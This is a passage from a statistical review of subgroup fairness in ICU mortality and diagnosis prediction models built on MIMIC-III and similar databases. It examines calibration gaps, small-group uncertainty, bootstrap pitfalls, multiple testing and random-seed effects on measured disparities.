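That reasoning is backwards for the precision-recall area, which rises with the death rate. If the model ranked both groups equally well, with an AUROC of 0.86 and bell-shaped distributions of scores, the precision-recall area would still be about 0.03 higher for White patients because of their higher death rate. Part of the Boston gap on this measure is therefore expected from the difference in death rates. That difference is no reason to give the AUROC gap either less or more weight.

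The paper makes the same mistake in two other conclusions. It attributes the model's good results for Hispanic patients in Boston to the group's low death rate of 7.3%, but a low death rate would reduce the precision-recall area. With only about eight deaths in the group, those results could easily be due to chance. The paper also argues that Black patients' equally low death rate in the final stage should have supported good performance. Elsewhere it correctly says that privately insured patients at Stanford had a lower precision-recall area because fewer of them died.

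The middle stage provides the best evidence of a Black–White gap. Death rates were 9.3% for Black patients and 8.7% for White patients, so the higher base rate should have very slightly raised the precision-recall area for Black patients. Their results were still clearly worse on both measures.

### Whose risk does the model underestimate?

In Boston, the model slightly underestimated average risk overall and significantly underestimated it for Medicare patients. Its average prediction was most accurate for privately insured patients. It slightly overestimated risk for Medicaid patients and overestimated it more for Hispanic patients.

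At Stanford, the unchanged model predicted an average risk of 7.0%, but 10.2% of patients died. It strongly underestimated risk for Medicare patients, while its scores for Medicaid and privately insured patients were still fairly accurate. It also underestimated women's risk more than men's, a difference that had not shown up in AUROC or the area under the precision-recall curve. The article also reports that differences between "socioeconomic groups" nearly disappeared, but "socioeconomic" is probably a mistake for "ethnic", because the Medicare result contradicts the claim. After retraining, the model underestimated risk in every group, and again more for women.

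Röösli and colleagues link the Medicare result to the shortage of deaths in the training data. A more direct explanation is that the model's 17 inputs do not include age. An 85-year-old and a 40-year-old with identical measurements get the same score, though the older patient is more likely to die. This makes scores too low for older people, who make up most Medicare patients, and too high for younger ones. If this is right, adding age should remove much of the error.

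After retraining, the model's average predicted risk was more accurate for Black patients than for any other group, even though the model was least accurate at ranking Black patients by risk. Both can be true because predictions can be right on average while individual patients are in the wrong order. Both results are uncertain, however, because the test set had about 53 Black patients, so one more death would raise their observed death rate by almost two percentage points.

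Röösli and colleagues also compared risk scores with patients' existing illnesses, measured by the Charlson score, which adds up points for 12 conditions. They could do this only at Stanford because MIMIC-III lacks patients' earlier medical records. At the same predicted risk, Medicare patients' Charlson scores were about one point higher than other patients', which is consistent with the model underestimating their risk. Among patients the Boston model rated as high-risk, Medicaid patients had high Charlson scores and privately insured patients had low ones. Röösli and colleagues suggest that this reflects unequal care, but the pattern disappeared when they used the retrained model on the same Stanford patients. They also acknowledge that few patients have such high risk scores.

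### Severity scores that hospitals already use

Researchers can test a neural network trained on MIMIC-III only on the patients held out of its training. Hospitals' standard severity scores were developed on other data, so they can be tested on nearly everyone in the database, which includes far more deaths in each group.

Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, tested two severity scores on MIMIC-III. OASIS (Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score) predicts death in hospital from ten variables recorded in the first 24 hours. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) rates the failure of six organ systems but gives no probability of death, so the researchers compared death rates among patients with similar SOFA scores. They excluded patients whose ethnicity was unknown and those younger than 16 or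 older than 89.

| | Hispanic | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU stays | 1,784 | 4,853 | 35,997 | 1,189 |
| Deaths | 134 | 443 | 4,114 | 156 |
| Deaths predicted by OASIS | 210 | 657 | 5,081 | 165 |
| Observed / predicted deaths | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| OASIS AUROC | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 95% interval for OASIS AUROC | 0.72–0.81 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.73–0.81 |
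| SOFA AUROC | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Death rate, SOFA 0–7 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Death rate, SOFA 8–11 | 18.2% | 24.4% | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| Death rate, SOFA above 11 | 61.2% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 54.1% |

OASIS ranked patients equally well in all four groups (p = 0.85). With 443 deaths among Black patients, the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a large Black–White gap in AUROC. This suggests that Black patients' outcomes are not generally harder to predict from early measurements. It doesn't contradict the finding of Röösli and colleagues, which concerned a different and more accurate model.

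The differences are in calibration. OASIS predicted too many deaths in every group, by 4.4 percentage points for Black patients, 4.3 for Hispanic patients, 2.7 for White patients and 0.8 for Asian patients. The ratios for Black and Hispanic patients differed significantly from those for White and Asian patients.

Overestimating risk could do a lot of harm if hospitals use the scores to ration care, though it does little if a high score only brings a nurse to the bedside. Sarkar and colleagues point to crisis guidelines from New York and Michigan, which proposed reviewing whether to continue treatment for patients whose SOFA score stayed between 8 and 11. In that range, Black and Hispanic patients died less often than White patients with similar scores, so the rule would have underestimated their chances of survival. The groups' death rates did not differ significantly above 11, a level the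 guidelines used as a possible cutoff for intensive care.

Two features of the data could exaggerate the calibration gap. First, the study leaves out patients of unknown ethnicity. Sarkar and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that ethnicity is missing for systematic reasons, but these patients die unusually often in MIMIC-III, so leaving them out may omit a larger share of the deaths among Black or Hispanic patients than among White patients. Second, the study's 43,823 "participants" outnumber the database's 38,597 adults because it counts stays rather than people. Someone who survives three admissions and dies in the fourth contributes at least four stays but only one hospital death. Black patients in the benchmark have more stays each than White patients, which would lower their death rate per stay.

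The lower ratio of observed to predicted deaths for Black patients also appears outside Boston. In 122,919 stays from the eICU database, the more elaborate APACHE IVa score (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) predicted 1,813 deaths among Black patients, and 1,219 occurred. Sarkar and colleagues report a ratio of 0.67 for Black patients, compared with 0.73 for Hispanic, 0.76 for White and 0.77 for Asian patients. The difference between Black and White patients is statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The ratios for Hispanic and White patients are much closer than they were in MIMIC-III, so the gap between those two groups may be partly specific to Boston.

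*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), a later audit of APACHE IVa and a newer machine-learning model, did not flag a Black–White gap. It used 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals and looked for differences within subsets of similar patients. But only 11% of the patients belonged to the minority group and deaths were rare, so one of its two ways of dividing patients left only two subsets to compare. An audit of that size could easily miss a difference that is clear in six times as many stays.

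*A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality*, led by researchers at the company Dascena, measured recall instead. It compared White with nonwhite patients among 28,460 people in MIMIC-III:

| Score or model | AUROC | Gap in share of deaths missed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS (Modified Early Warning Score) | 0.58 | 7.4 points | < 0.001 |
| SAPS II (Simplified Acute Physiology Score) | 0.66 | 3.8 points | 0.006 |
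| APACHE | 0.70 | 1.9 points | not significant |
| Dascena's model | 0.78 | 1.6 points | 0.20 |

The results give the size of each gap but not which group was worse off. The study's stated outcome is death in hospital, but it lists 9,191 patients as deceased, and the entire adult database has only 5,748 in-hospital deaths. The count must therefore include people who died after leaving hospital. If the model's outcome also included them, these gaps are for a different outcome from the one used in the other studies.

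### Two more models trained on MIMIC-III

*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer neural network on in-hospital mortality after 48 hours. The network uses admission notes and demographic details as well as measurements. The paper reports group sizes, deaths and uncertainty intervals, which makes its results unusually easy to judge.

| Group | Test patients | Deaths | AUROC | Precision-recall area (95% interval) |
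|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,099 | 359 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| White | 2,229 | 253 | 0.89 | 0.62 (0.56–0.67) |
| Black | 270 | 24 | 0.86 | 0.45 (0.23–0.63) |
| Hispanic | 106 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.77 (0.43–0.99) |
| Asian | 61 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.56 (0.26–0.94) |
| Other | 433 | 66 | 0.90 | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) |
| Men | 1,732 | 193 | 0.90 | 0.65 (0.59–0.72) |
| Women | 1,367 | 166 | 0.88 | 0.57 (0.50–0.66) |

Using 1,000 bootstrap samples, Roller and colleagues found a significantly higher area under the precision-recall curve for White patients than for Black patients. They found no significant difference between men and women, Hispanic and White patients, or White and Asian patients. The area for Black women was only 0.36, but that estimate must be based on fewer than 24 deaths, since there were 24 among all Black patients.

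The evidence for a Black–White difference is weaker than it sounds. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only better performance in White patients. Judging by the intervals, the gap of 0.17 is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is borderline in a one-sided test and would not be significant in the usual two-sided test. The death rates also differ, at 11.4% for White patients and 8.9% for Black patients. If the model ranked patients equally well in both groups and the scores were bell-shaped, that difference alone would produce a gap of about 0.05.

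This result also does not independently confirm the one from Boston. The group sizes suggest that Roller and colleagues used nearly the same benchmark test patients as Röösli and colleagues, except those without suitable notes. If so, two different models were relatively poor at ranking the same few Black patients who died.

In *Comparison between machine learning methods for mortality prediction for sepsis patients*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found a different pattern among 5,783 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained 16 kinds of model on age, the SOFA score and an inflammation score, and tested them on 30% of the patients. One typical model had an AUROC of 0.78 overall, 0.75 for Black patients, 0.56 for Hispanic patients and 0.50 for Asian patients, which is no better than guessing. Most of the 16 models did significantly worse for Hispanic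 and Asian patients than for the whole test set. The models showed few or no significant differences by sex or insurance.

The test set had 50 Asian and 56 Hispanic patients. At the groups' overall death rates, about seven of the Asian patients and five of the Hispanic patients would have died. The agreement between the 16 models is weak additional evidence, since they all used the same three inputs and the same patients. Roller and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97 for these two groups with similarly few deaths, while OASIS, tested on data that included 156 Asian and 134 Hispanic deaths, performed about as well for them as for everyone else. The poor results in sepsis are therefore probably due at least largely to chance, as is the even larger drop among Spanish speakers, of whom the test set had only 39.

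### Recent studies

*Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* used MIMIC-III to forecast patients' measurements rather than deaths. Its LSTM had a typical error of 0.082 overall, 0.083 for women and 0.081 for men. The error varied more by age (0.088 for patients aged 65 and over, 0.076 for younger ones) and most by severity, reaching 0.104 for patients with a SOFA score of 8 or more. A difference in how sick two groups are could therefore produce a much larger gap in error than the one between the sexes.

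Other studies used MIMIC-IV. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* predicted death within 30 days and tested the model on 9,806 stays. The AUROC ranged only from 0.88 to 0.91 across racial groups and differed modestly by sex. Calibration was off by +2.4 points for Black patients and −3.0 points for patients of other or unknown race. The high death rate among patients of unknown race suggests that a plus sign means predictions were too high. If so, the result for Black patients matches the overestimate that Sarkar and colleagues found. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, with 64,015 patients, also found particularly poor calibration for patients with missing demographic information. The updated SOFA score ranked patients less well as age increased and among those whose main language was not English.

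### Where the studies agree

The table compares the direction of each gap in the studies that report one. "Worse" and "better" describe how well the model ranks the first group compared with the second, and the last three rows give the error in average predicted risk. Only the Black–White gap has the same direction in most of the trained models, and much of that agreement comes from the same Boston patients. Evidence from models that use only notes is inconclusive, because very few of their recall gaps for Black patients remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

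| | Röösli and colleagues, Boston | Same model at Stanford | Retrained at Stanford | Roller and colleagues | Wang and colleagues (sepsis) | Sarkar and colleagues (OASIS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black vs White | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | No clear difference | No difference |
| Hispanic vs White | Better | Slightly better | No difference | Better, not significant | Worse, mostly not significant | No difference |
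| Asian vs White | – | Slightly better | No difference | Mixed, not significant | Worse | No difference |
| Women vs men | No difference | No difference | Better | Worse, not significant | Little or no difference | – |
| Medicaid vs private | Worse | No difference | Worse | – | Little or no difference | – |
| Predicted risk, Black | – | – | Too low | – | – | Too high |
| Predicted risk, Hispanic | Too high | – | Too low | – | – | Too high |
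| Predicted risk, Medicare | Too low | Too low | Too low | – | – | – |

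## How precisely can a group's performance be estimated?

A group's measured recall or AUROC depends on which of its patients happened to fall in the test set, and most ethnic groups in MIMIC-III have only a handful of deaths there. Amir and colleagues don't report deaths by group for their mortality test set, but these can be estimated reasonably well from the groups' death rates in the full benchmark cohort. The table is for a hypothetical model that flags about 29% of the deaths in every group.

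| Group | Test patients | Death rate | Expected deaths | Deaths flagged | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,860 | 12.9% | 240 | 69 | 23% to 35% |
| Black | 226 | 9.2% | 21 | 6 | 14% to 50% |
| Hispanic | 84 | 8.1% | 7 | 2 | 8% to 64% |
| Asian | 49 | 13.8% | 7 | 2 | 8% to 64% |

The last column uses Wilson's method, which finds the values of true recall that are compatible with the observed count. (True recall here means the recall the same model would have on an unlimited number of similar patients.) If the model flags a share p of n deaths, and z = 1.96, the interval is

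[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For two deaths out of seven, this gives

(0.286 + 0.274 ± 1.96 × √(0.0292 + 0.0196)) / 1.549 = 0.08 to 0.64

The simpler textbook interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), would run from −5% to 62%, and a negative recall is impossible.

This result could easily come from a model that flags one in ten dying Asian patients or from one that flags six in ten. The Hispanic group has nearly twice as many patients as the Asian group, but this doesn't make its recall estimate any more precise, because recall is calculated only from patients who died.

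### The same calculation for AUROC

AUROC uses the survivors as well, so one might hope for better precision. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) from the AUROC, A, the number of deaths, d, and the number of survivors, s:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (s − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (d × s)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the probability that two random patients who die both score higher than one random survivor. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the probability that one patient who dies scores higher than two survivors. With an AUROC of 0.85, Q₁ − A² is 0.0166 and Q₂ − A² is 0.0586. For the 7 deaths and 42 survivors in the Asian group,

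SE² = (0.1275 + 6 × 0.0166 + 41 × 0.0586) / 294 = 0.0089, so SE ≈ 0.09

For the 240 deaths and 1,620 survivors in the White group,

SE² = (0.1275 + 239 × 0.0166 + 1,619 × 0.0586) / 388,800 = 0.00025, so SE ≈ 0.016

The standard errors for Hispanic and Black patients are 0.09 and 0.05, respectively. For Asian patients, more than 90% of the squared standard error comes from the last term, which is roughly 0.0586 divided by the number of deaths, so adding survivors to the sample would improve precision very little.

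The formula somewhat overstates the uncertainty. For the full benchmark test set it gives an interval of about ±0.024, while the bootstrap of Röösli and colleagues gave about ±0.019. Reducing the Asian group's standard error in the same proportion would still leave it at about 0.07, so the true value behind an estimated AUROC of 0.85 could easily be 0.75 or 0.95.

Amir and colleagues confirmed the effect of group size by cutting every group in the test data down to the size of the smallest and measuring performance again. The results for White patients then varied about as widely as those for minority patients. Other medical datasets have the same problem. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a study of heart ultrasound, the intervals for balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) span 21 percentage points for White patients and between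 67 and 100 points, the full possible range, for the other groups.

### What could the whole cohort show?

The test set is only about 15% of the benchmark cohort. Even a test on every patient in the cohort would include about 1,941 deaths among White patients but only about 185 among Black, 68 among Asian and 55 among Hispanic patients.

Whether that is enough depends on the size of the gap and on the power the researcher wants, which is the probability of getting a significant result when the gap is real. The usual target is 80%. If the model's recall is 30% in one group and 40% in another, the number of deaths needed in each group is

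n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

A larger comparison group reduces the number of deaths needed in the smaller group, but only up to a point. When the larger group has ten times as many deaths, the smaller group needs about 190 if its recall is higher and about 199 if its recall is lower. Black patients, with 185 deaths, fall just short, and the power to detect a recall of 30% for them against 40% for White patients would be about 77%. The Asian and Hispanic groups have far too few deaths.

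The next table gives the smallest true gap from White patients that a study would detect 80% of the time. The recall figures assume an average recall of 35%, and the AUROC figures again use the Hanley–McNeil formula with an AUROC of 0.85.

| Group | Deaths in test set | Recall gap | AUROC gap | Deaths in whole cohort | Recall gap | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 21 | 30 points | 0.16 | 185 | 10 points | 0.05 |
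| Asian | 7 | 51 points | 0.27 | 68 | 16 points | 0.09 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 51 points | 0.26 | 55 | 18 points | 0.09 |

In the test set, recall for Asian or Hispanic patients would have to be at least 51 points lower for the shortfall to be reliably detectable, which is impossible if overall recall is 35%. Roller and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients, and even an analysis of the whole cohort would probably miss this 0.03 difference. A gap that small may not matter much to a hospital, but a 15-point gap in recall would, and an analysis of the test set would usually miss that too.

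Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recommend judging each gap against the smallest gap that the data could detect. They simulated 16 diseases and 15 patient attributes, such as income and housing. Across the attributes, the number of significant results had a correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and 0.78 with the gap divided by its smallest detectable size. Whether a gap is significant therefore depends partly on how much data there is for that attribute, and the same arithmetic applies to real patients.

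### What does a bootstrap leave out?

Most studies of MIMIC-III estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping the test set. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 samples and Röösli and colleagues drew 10,000. Each sample contains some patients more than once and others not at all, and the spread of the results across samples shows how much the measure depends on which patients were in the test set.

The test-set bootstrap keeps the model fixed, so its interval describes one trained model. It doesn't account for the different gap that other training patients or another random seed could have produced, or for any error in choosing the decision threshold on the validation data. That is fine for a hospital that has already bought a model and wants to know how well it works. But a claim that a type of model, or MIMIC-III as training data, disadvantages a group needs a wider interval. Increasing the number of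 bootstrap samples from 1,000 to 10,000 doesn't address this, because it only makes the ends of the same interval more exact.

Some patients have several ICU stays, so drawing stays independently makes the interval too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by drawing patients and including all of each drawn patient's stays.

In the mortality task, every in-hospital death belongs to a different patient, so repeated stays by the same patient don't affect the precision of recall. They also have little effect on the precision of AUROC, where most of the error comes from the deaths. They matter more for specificity and calibration. They also matter more in the phenotype task, because a patient with chronic kidney disease probably has it at every stay, and a model that misses it once is likely to miss it again. The correction for repeated stays will usually be largest for Black patients, who have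 more stays per person than the other groups.

### The bootstrap with a handful of deaths

The bootstrap resamples only the observed deaths. If a model flagged two of seven deaths, drawing seven at a time with replacement gives a 95% interval for recall of 0% to 57%, compared with Wilson's 8% to 64%. The bootstrap's lower end is wrong, since a model that flagged two deaths can't have a recall of zero.

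The result is worse if the model flags none of the seven deaths. Recall is then zero in every bootstrap sample, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's method gives 0% to 35%. A researcher who relied on the bootstrap would conclude that recall was significantly lower than for White patients. But if recall were the same for every group, at the overall 25.5% that Röösli and colleagues measured, the model would still miss all seven deaths about 13% of the time (0.745⁷). The test's false positive rate would therefore be at least 13% instead of the intended 5%.

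The phenotype task has more positive cases, but sometimes not many more. Amir and colleagues had 95 Asian patients in their phenotype test set. If these patients had each condition as often as everyone else, about 39 would have high blood pressure, but only seven would have shock and four would have "other lower respiratory disease".

AUROC has a similar weakness. If every patient who died scored higher than every survivor, the AUROC is 1 in every bootstrap sample where it is defined, and the interval again has no width. AUROC is undefined in samples with no deaths, and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) skips them. With seven deaths among 49 patients, this removes only about one in 1,900 samples, but with a single death it removes more than a third.

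Better intervals are readily available. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses Wilson's method for recall and specificity, and Noman and colleagues use it for recall. For AUROC, the software package *meval* (2025) normally uses DeLong's method. It switches to Newcombe's if a group has 50 patients or fewer or an AUROC of exactly 1, because DeLong's intervals miss the true value too often in those cases.

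### Many comparisons

When there is no real gap, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 on average. Zhang and colleagues ran 57 tasks, so each of their group comparisons should produce about three significant gaps by chance (57 × 0.05 = 2.85). If the tasks were independent, chance alone would produce four or more in 32% of studies and five or more in 16%.

The four significant recall gaps for White patients and the five for Black patients are therefore weak evidence of a real disparity. The tasks overlap heavily, so a few unusual patients can create gaps in several related tasks at once, and seven or eight significant gaps would be less surprising here than in 57 separate experiments. Even allowing for this overlap, the 33 gaps for Medicare patients are too many to attribute to chance.

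The 5% false-alarm rate may also be too low for the ethnic groups. Zhang and colleagues compared each one with whichever of the other four differed from it most. Choosing the largest of four differences can raise the rate to as much as 20%, which would mean up to 11 chance findings per group, and none of their recall counts for an ethnic group is higher than ten. The 20% is a worst case, because the four comparisons share a group and their errors tend to be correlated. The gaps for Hispanic patients and for the "other" group also all point the same way, which is harder to attribute to chance, although they all come from the same set of test patients.

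The Bonferroni correction, one of two common corrections for multiple tests, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 57 tasks, a gap would need a p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference) below 0.0009 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm under 5%, but it makes real gaps in small groups still harder to detect. It also requires more than 1,000 bootstrap samples, because with 1,000, a single sample on the wrong side of zero gives a p-value of at least 0.001, which is above the threshold.

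The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Zhang and colleagues used in their appendix, is more lenient. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/57, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. This is meant to keep the share of false findings among those accepted to no more than about 5%. Neither procedure can correct p-values that were too small to begin with, whether because a bootstrap interval had zero width or because the researcher picked the comparison group after seeing the results.

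### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Studies with several groups often report the gap in performance between the best and worst groups. Chance can make one group's performance look better or worse than it is, but it nearly always widens this gap.

Chance alone can produce large gaps between groups in the mortality test set, where the four ethnic groups have 240, 21, 7 and 7 deaths. If a model's true recall were exactly 30% in every group, the highest and lowest measured recall would still differ by about 27 points on average. A reported gap of that size would therefore not be evidence, by itself, that the model performs worse for some groups.

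Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this happens with every common summary of group differences, including the largest gap, the average distance from the mean and the variance. For the variance they give an exact formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

If every group's true recall is 30%, the squared standard errors for the four groups are 0.0009, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03, which average 0.018. Sampling error alone would then give the groups' measured recalls a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points (√0.018). Sampling error also makes comparisons between attributes misleading, because sex divides the test set into two large groups while ethnicity divides it into one large group and several tiny ones. Ethnicity will therefore appear to matter more even if neither attribute affects recall.

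The formula suggests subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance. But bootstrapping the corrected variance again gives wrong results, because each bootstrap sample adds a second layer of random variation. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from the variance in each bootstrap sample. In simulations with 100 groups that truly differed, their 95% intervals contained the true variance 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 68% with the single correction and 10% to 15% with no correction. When the groups did not differ, only the double correction worked.

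They also tried the correction on US census data, using a model that predicts who earns over $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated definite differences in recall by race and by age, but the corrected intervals for both differences included zero.

Selecting results by significance also exaggerates gaps, even with only two groups. If one group has seven deaths and the other has 240, a recall gap must be at least about 36 points to be significant. If the true gap is five points, any significant estimate will be at least seven times the true size, and may even be in the wrong direction. Small studies that report only significant gaps make disparities look both rarer and larger than they are.

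Chen and colleagues note in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that the smaller ethnic groups "tend towards extremes". Differences in death rates explain some of this, but groups with fewer patients would tend towards extremes even without those differences.

### Black women on Medicaid

Combining attributes makes the groups even smaller. Women account for 45% of stays in the benchmark's mortality task and Medicaid patients for 8.6%. If these shares were the same among Black patients, the 226 in the test set would include about nine Black women on Medicaid, and fewer than one of them would have died. The true numbers are probably higher, since Medicaid is likely to be more common among Black patients than White ones, but doubling them would still leave fewer than two deaths. The whole cohort would have about 78 stays and seven deaths in this group, enough to estimate performance for Black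 women on Medicaid about as precisely as the test set allows for Asian patients.

Groups are also small in the newer MIMIC-IV. The 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance that Noman and colleagues tested had a median size between 45 and 46 patients. Black women on Medicaid are missing from the detailed results because fewer than five of them died.

Even the combinations with more data are hard to tell apart. The Wilson interval for recall is 74% to 99% for Black women on Medicare (17 of 18 deaths flagged) and 12% to 77% for Black women with "other" insurance (2 of 5). A direct test of the difference gives p = 0.02, but this is weak evidence because 30 combinations make 435 possible pairs, about 22 of which would reach p < 0.05 by chance.

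Noman and colleagues also point to White patients, whose recall ranged from 68% to 78% across four combinations with 41 to 101 deaths each. Chance alone could easily produce this range. Their evidence on false alarms is stronger. Among patients of "other" ethnicity, the false positive rate was 21% for women with "other" insurance (90 survivors) and 37% for women on Medicare (105 survivors). The difference has a p-value of about 0.015, though it is again the largest of several. In general, when a dataset has few deaths, differences in false alarms are much easier to detect than differences in missed deaths, which most researchers consider more important.

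### Cross-validation

The simplest way to include more deaths in the estimate is to test the model on every patient. In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the cohort into five parts, trains a model on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The estimate of recall for Black patients then uses all 185 deaths instead of 21, and its standard error falls from 10 percentage points to about 3.4.

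Five-fold cross-validation estimates the average performance of five models, each trained on slightly different data, rather than the performance of one model that a hospital could use. All of a patient's stays must go into the same fold. Any two of the models share three-quarters of their training data, so the five results are not independent and the spread between them is a poor guide to the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues based their intervals for the ethnic groups on differences across five folds, which is one reason to treat those intervals with caution. Pooling the predictions from all five folds and then bootstrapping patients is probably safer, though it still leaves out the variation from training.

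Cross-validation also replaces the benchmark's fixed test set, so the results can't be compared directly with those of earlier papers. This trade-off seems worthwhile for studies of disparities. But even with cross-validation, the cohort provides only 68 deaths among Asian patients and 55 among Hispanic patients.

### Borrowing from other groups

Statistical models can make estimates for small groups more stable by drawing on the larger ones. A basic version is the empirical Bayes estimate, which moves each group's measured result towards the overall average:

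estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (measured − average)

Here σ is the group's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between groups. Suppose average recall is 30% and τ is 5 percentage points. The fraction in brackets is then 0.74 for White patients, 0.20 for Black patients and 0.08 for Asian patients. If the model flagged four of the seven deaths among Asian patients, a recall of 57%, the estimate would be 32%. If it flagged none, the estimate would be 28%.

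Partially pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average, and they prevent extreme claims based on seven deaths. But only 8% of the weight in the Asian estimate comes from Asian patients, so if the model failed them, the method would hide it. The amount of pooling depends on τ, the spread in performance between groups, and four or five groups are too few to estimate τ well.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use a more flexible version. They fit a regression that predicts each group's performance from its race, age band and sex, a separate term for each exact combination of the three, and average clinical characteristics such as earlier hospital visits. A penalty pushes the terms towards zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the regression returns each group's raw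 result, while a very large penalty gives every group the same value. They choose a penalty in between by cross-validation.

One test of the regression used hospital patients with diabetes. A sample of 5,000 included 2,689 women, but only six Hispanic women over 80. The regression was much more accurate than the raw results for groups of 25 or fewer, and its intervals were up to 20% narrower while still containing the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% is useful, but the interval for Asian patients in MIMIC-III would still be roughly 45 points wide.

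The regression gains most of its precision by assuming that the effects of race, sex and age mostly add up. If a model fails Black women on Medicaid in a way that it doesn't fail Black patients, women or Medicaid patients in general, only a separate term for that combination can capture the failure, and the penalty will usually remove that term when there are so few deaths. Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing whether such terms improve the fit, but the test also has little power with so few deaths. In the diabetes data, they detected no variation between groups in the share of missed cases. They conclude that the sample was too small to tell, and warn against reading the result as evidence of equal performance.

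*Model-based metrics* (2021) instead models the risk scores, given the outcome, the group and other patient characteristics, and calculates recall or AUROC from the fitted model. This uses more information than a count of flagged deaths, but it requires assuming the right shape for the score distribution. In the comparison by Herlihy and colleagues, its intervals were the narrowest but missed the true value far too often.

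### How small is too small?

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, leave the estimates unchanged and choose the test according to the group's size. They compare the share of people flagged in a group with the share among everyone else. If both sets include at least 30 flagged and 30 unflagged people, they use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which first treats all rates as equally plausible and then updates that assumption with the observed counts.

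When a model flags two of seven deaths, the Bayesian calculation gives a range of 9% to 65% for recall, almost the same as Wilson's interval. Even a better method can't produce a range that is both accurate and narrow from so few deaths.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate the group size below which no result could be significant. If a model flags 10% of people, a group needs at least 35 members, all unflagged, to show that the model flags the group too rarely. The benchmark's mortality model flags only about 5% of stays, which raises the minimum to about 75 patients. The test set has only 49 Asian patients, so the model could flag none of them and the result would still not be significant. At the 25.5% recall that Röösli and colleagues report, a group would need at least 13 deaths for missing all of them to be significant.

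Researchers could calculate such limits before testing any model and report which groups their study can assess. A larger database allows more precise estimates, but some groups can still be too small to assess. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) uses more than 250,000 critical-care admissions from two databases to examine where two models of similar overall accuracy disagree about patients. Only the broad group of patients with heart diagnoses had enough data for a statistically clear result. A smaller group, defined by age as well as heart diagnosis, showed high disagreement, but the estimate was too uncertain to class the group as a priority.

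## How much does a measured gap depend on the random seed?

Adding test patients gives a more precise estimate of one model's group gaps, but retraining with a different random seed can produce a model with different gaps. The seed fixes the random choices in training a neural network, mainly its starting weights and the order of the training patients. Two researchers with the same data and code but different seeds will usually get models that make different predictions for some patients.

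Amir and colleagues measured how much the seed affects the measured gap in models that make predictions from MIMIC-III notes. They took ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT already trained on scientific and clinical text, and added a layer that turns its output into a risk score. They trained it for the mortality task and each of the 25 phenotype tasks with 1,000 pairs of seeds, one for the starting weights and one for the order of the data. The training and test patients stayed the same. For each run, they compared the AUROC of men, women and four ethnic groups with the overall AUROC.

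### Similar models, different gaps

Amir and colleagues' main example is shock, which about 7% of the patients have. Across all the seeds, the AUROC of individual groups ranged from roughly 0.2 below the overall AUROC to 0.2 above it, and it varied most for the minority groups. Many of these models were too poor to use. To choose models as a researcher would, they kept only the seeds whose AUROC on the validation data was within 0.01 of the best. Among those seeds, the groups' differences from overall AUROC on the test data still ranged from about −0.10 to +0.05. A researcher could reasonably have published any of these models, and the reported disparity would have depended on which one.

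Results for some tasks differ from those for shock. The table gives the approximate range of differences from overall AUROC across all groups and seeds, estimated from the scales of the published charts.

| Task | All seeds | Seeds near the best on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| In-hospital mortality | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| Shock | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.10 to 0.05 |
| Stroke and related disease | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
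| High blood pressure | −0.2 to 0.1 | −0.10 to 0.05 |
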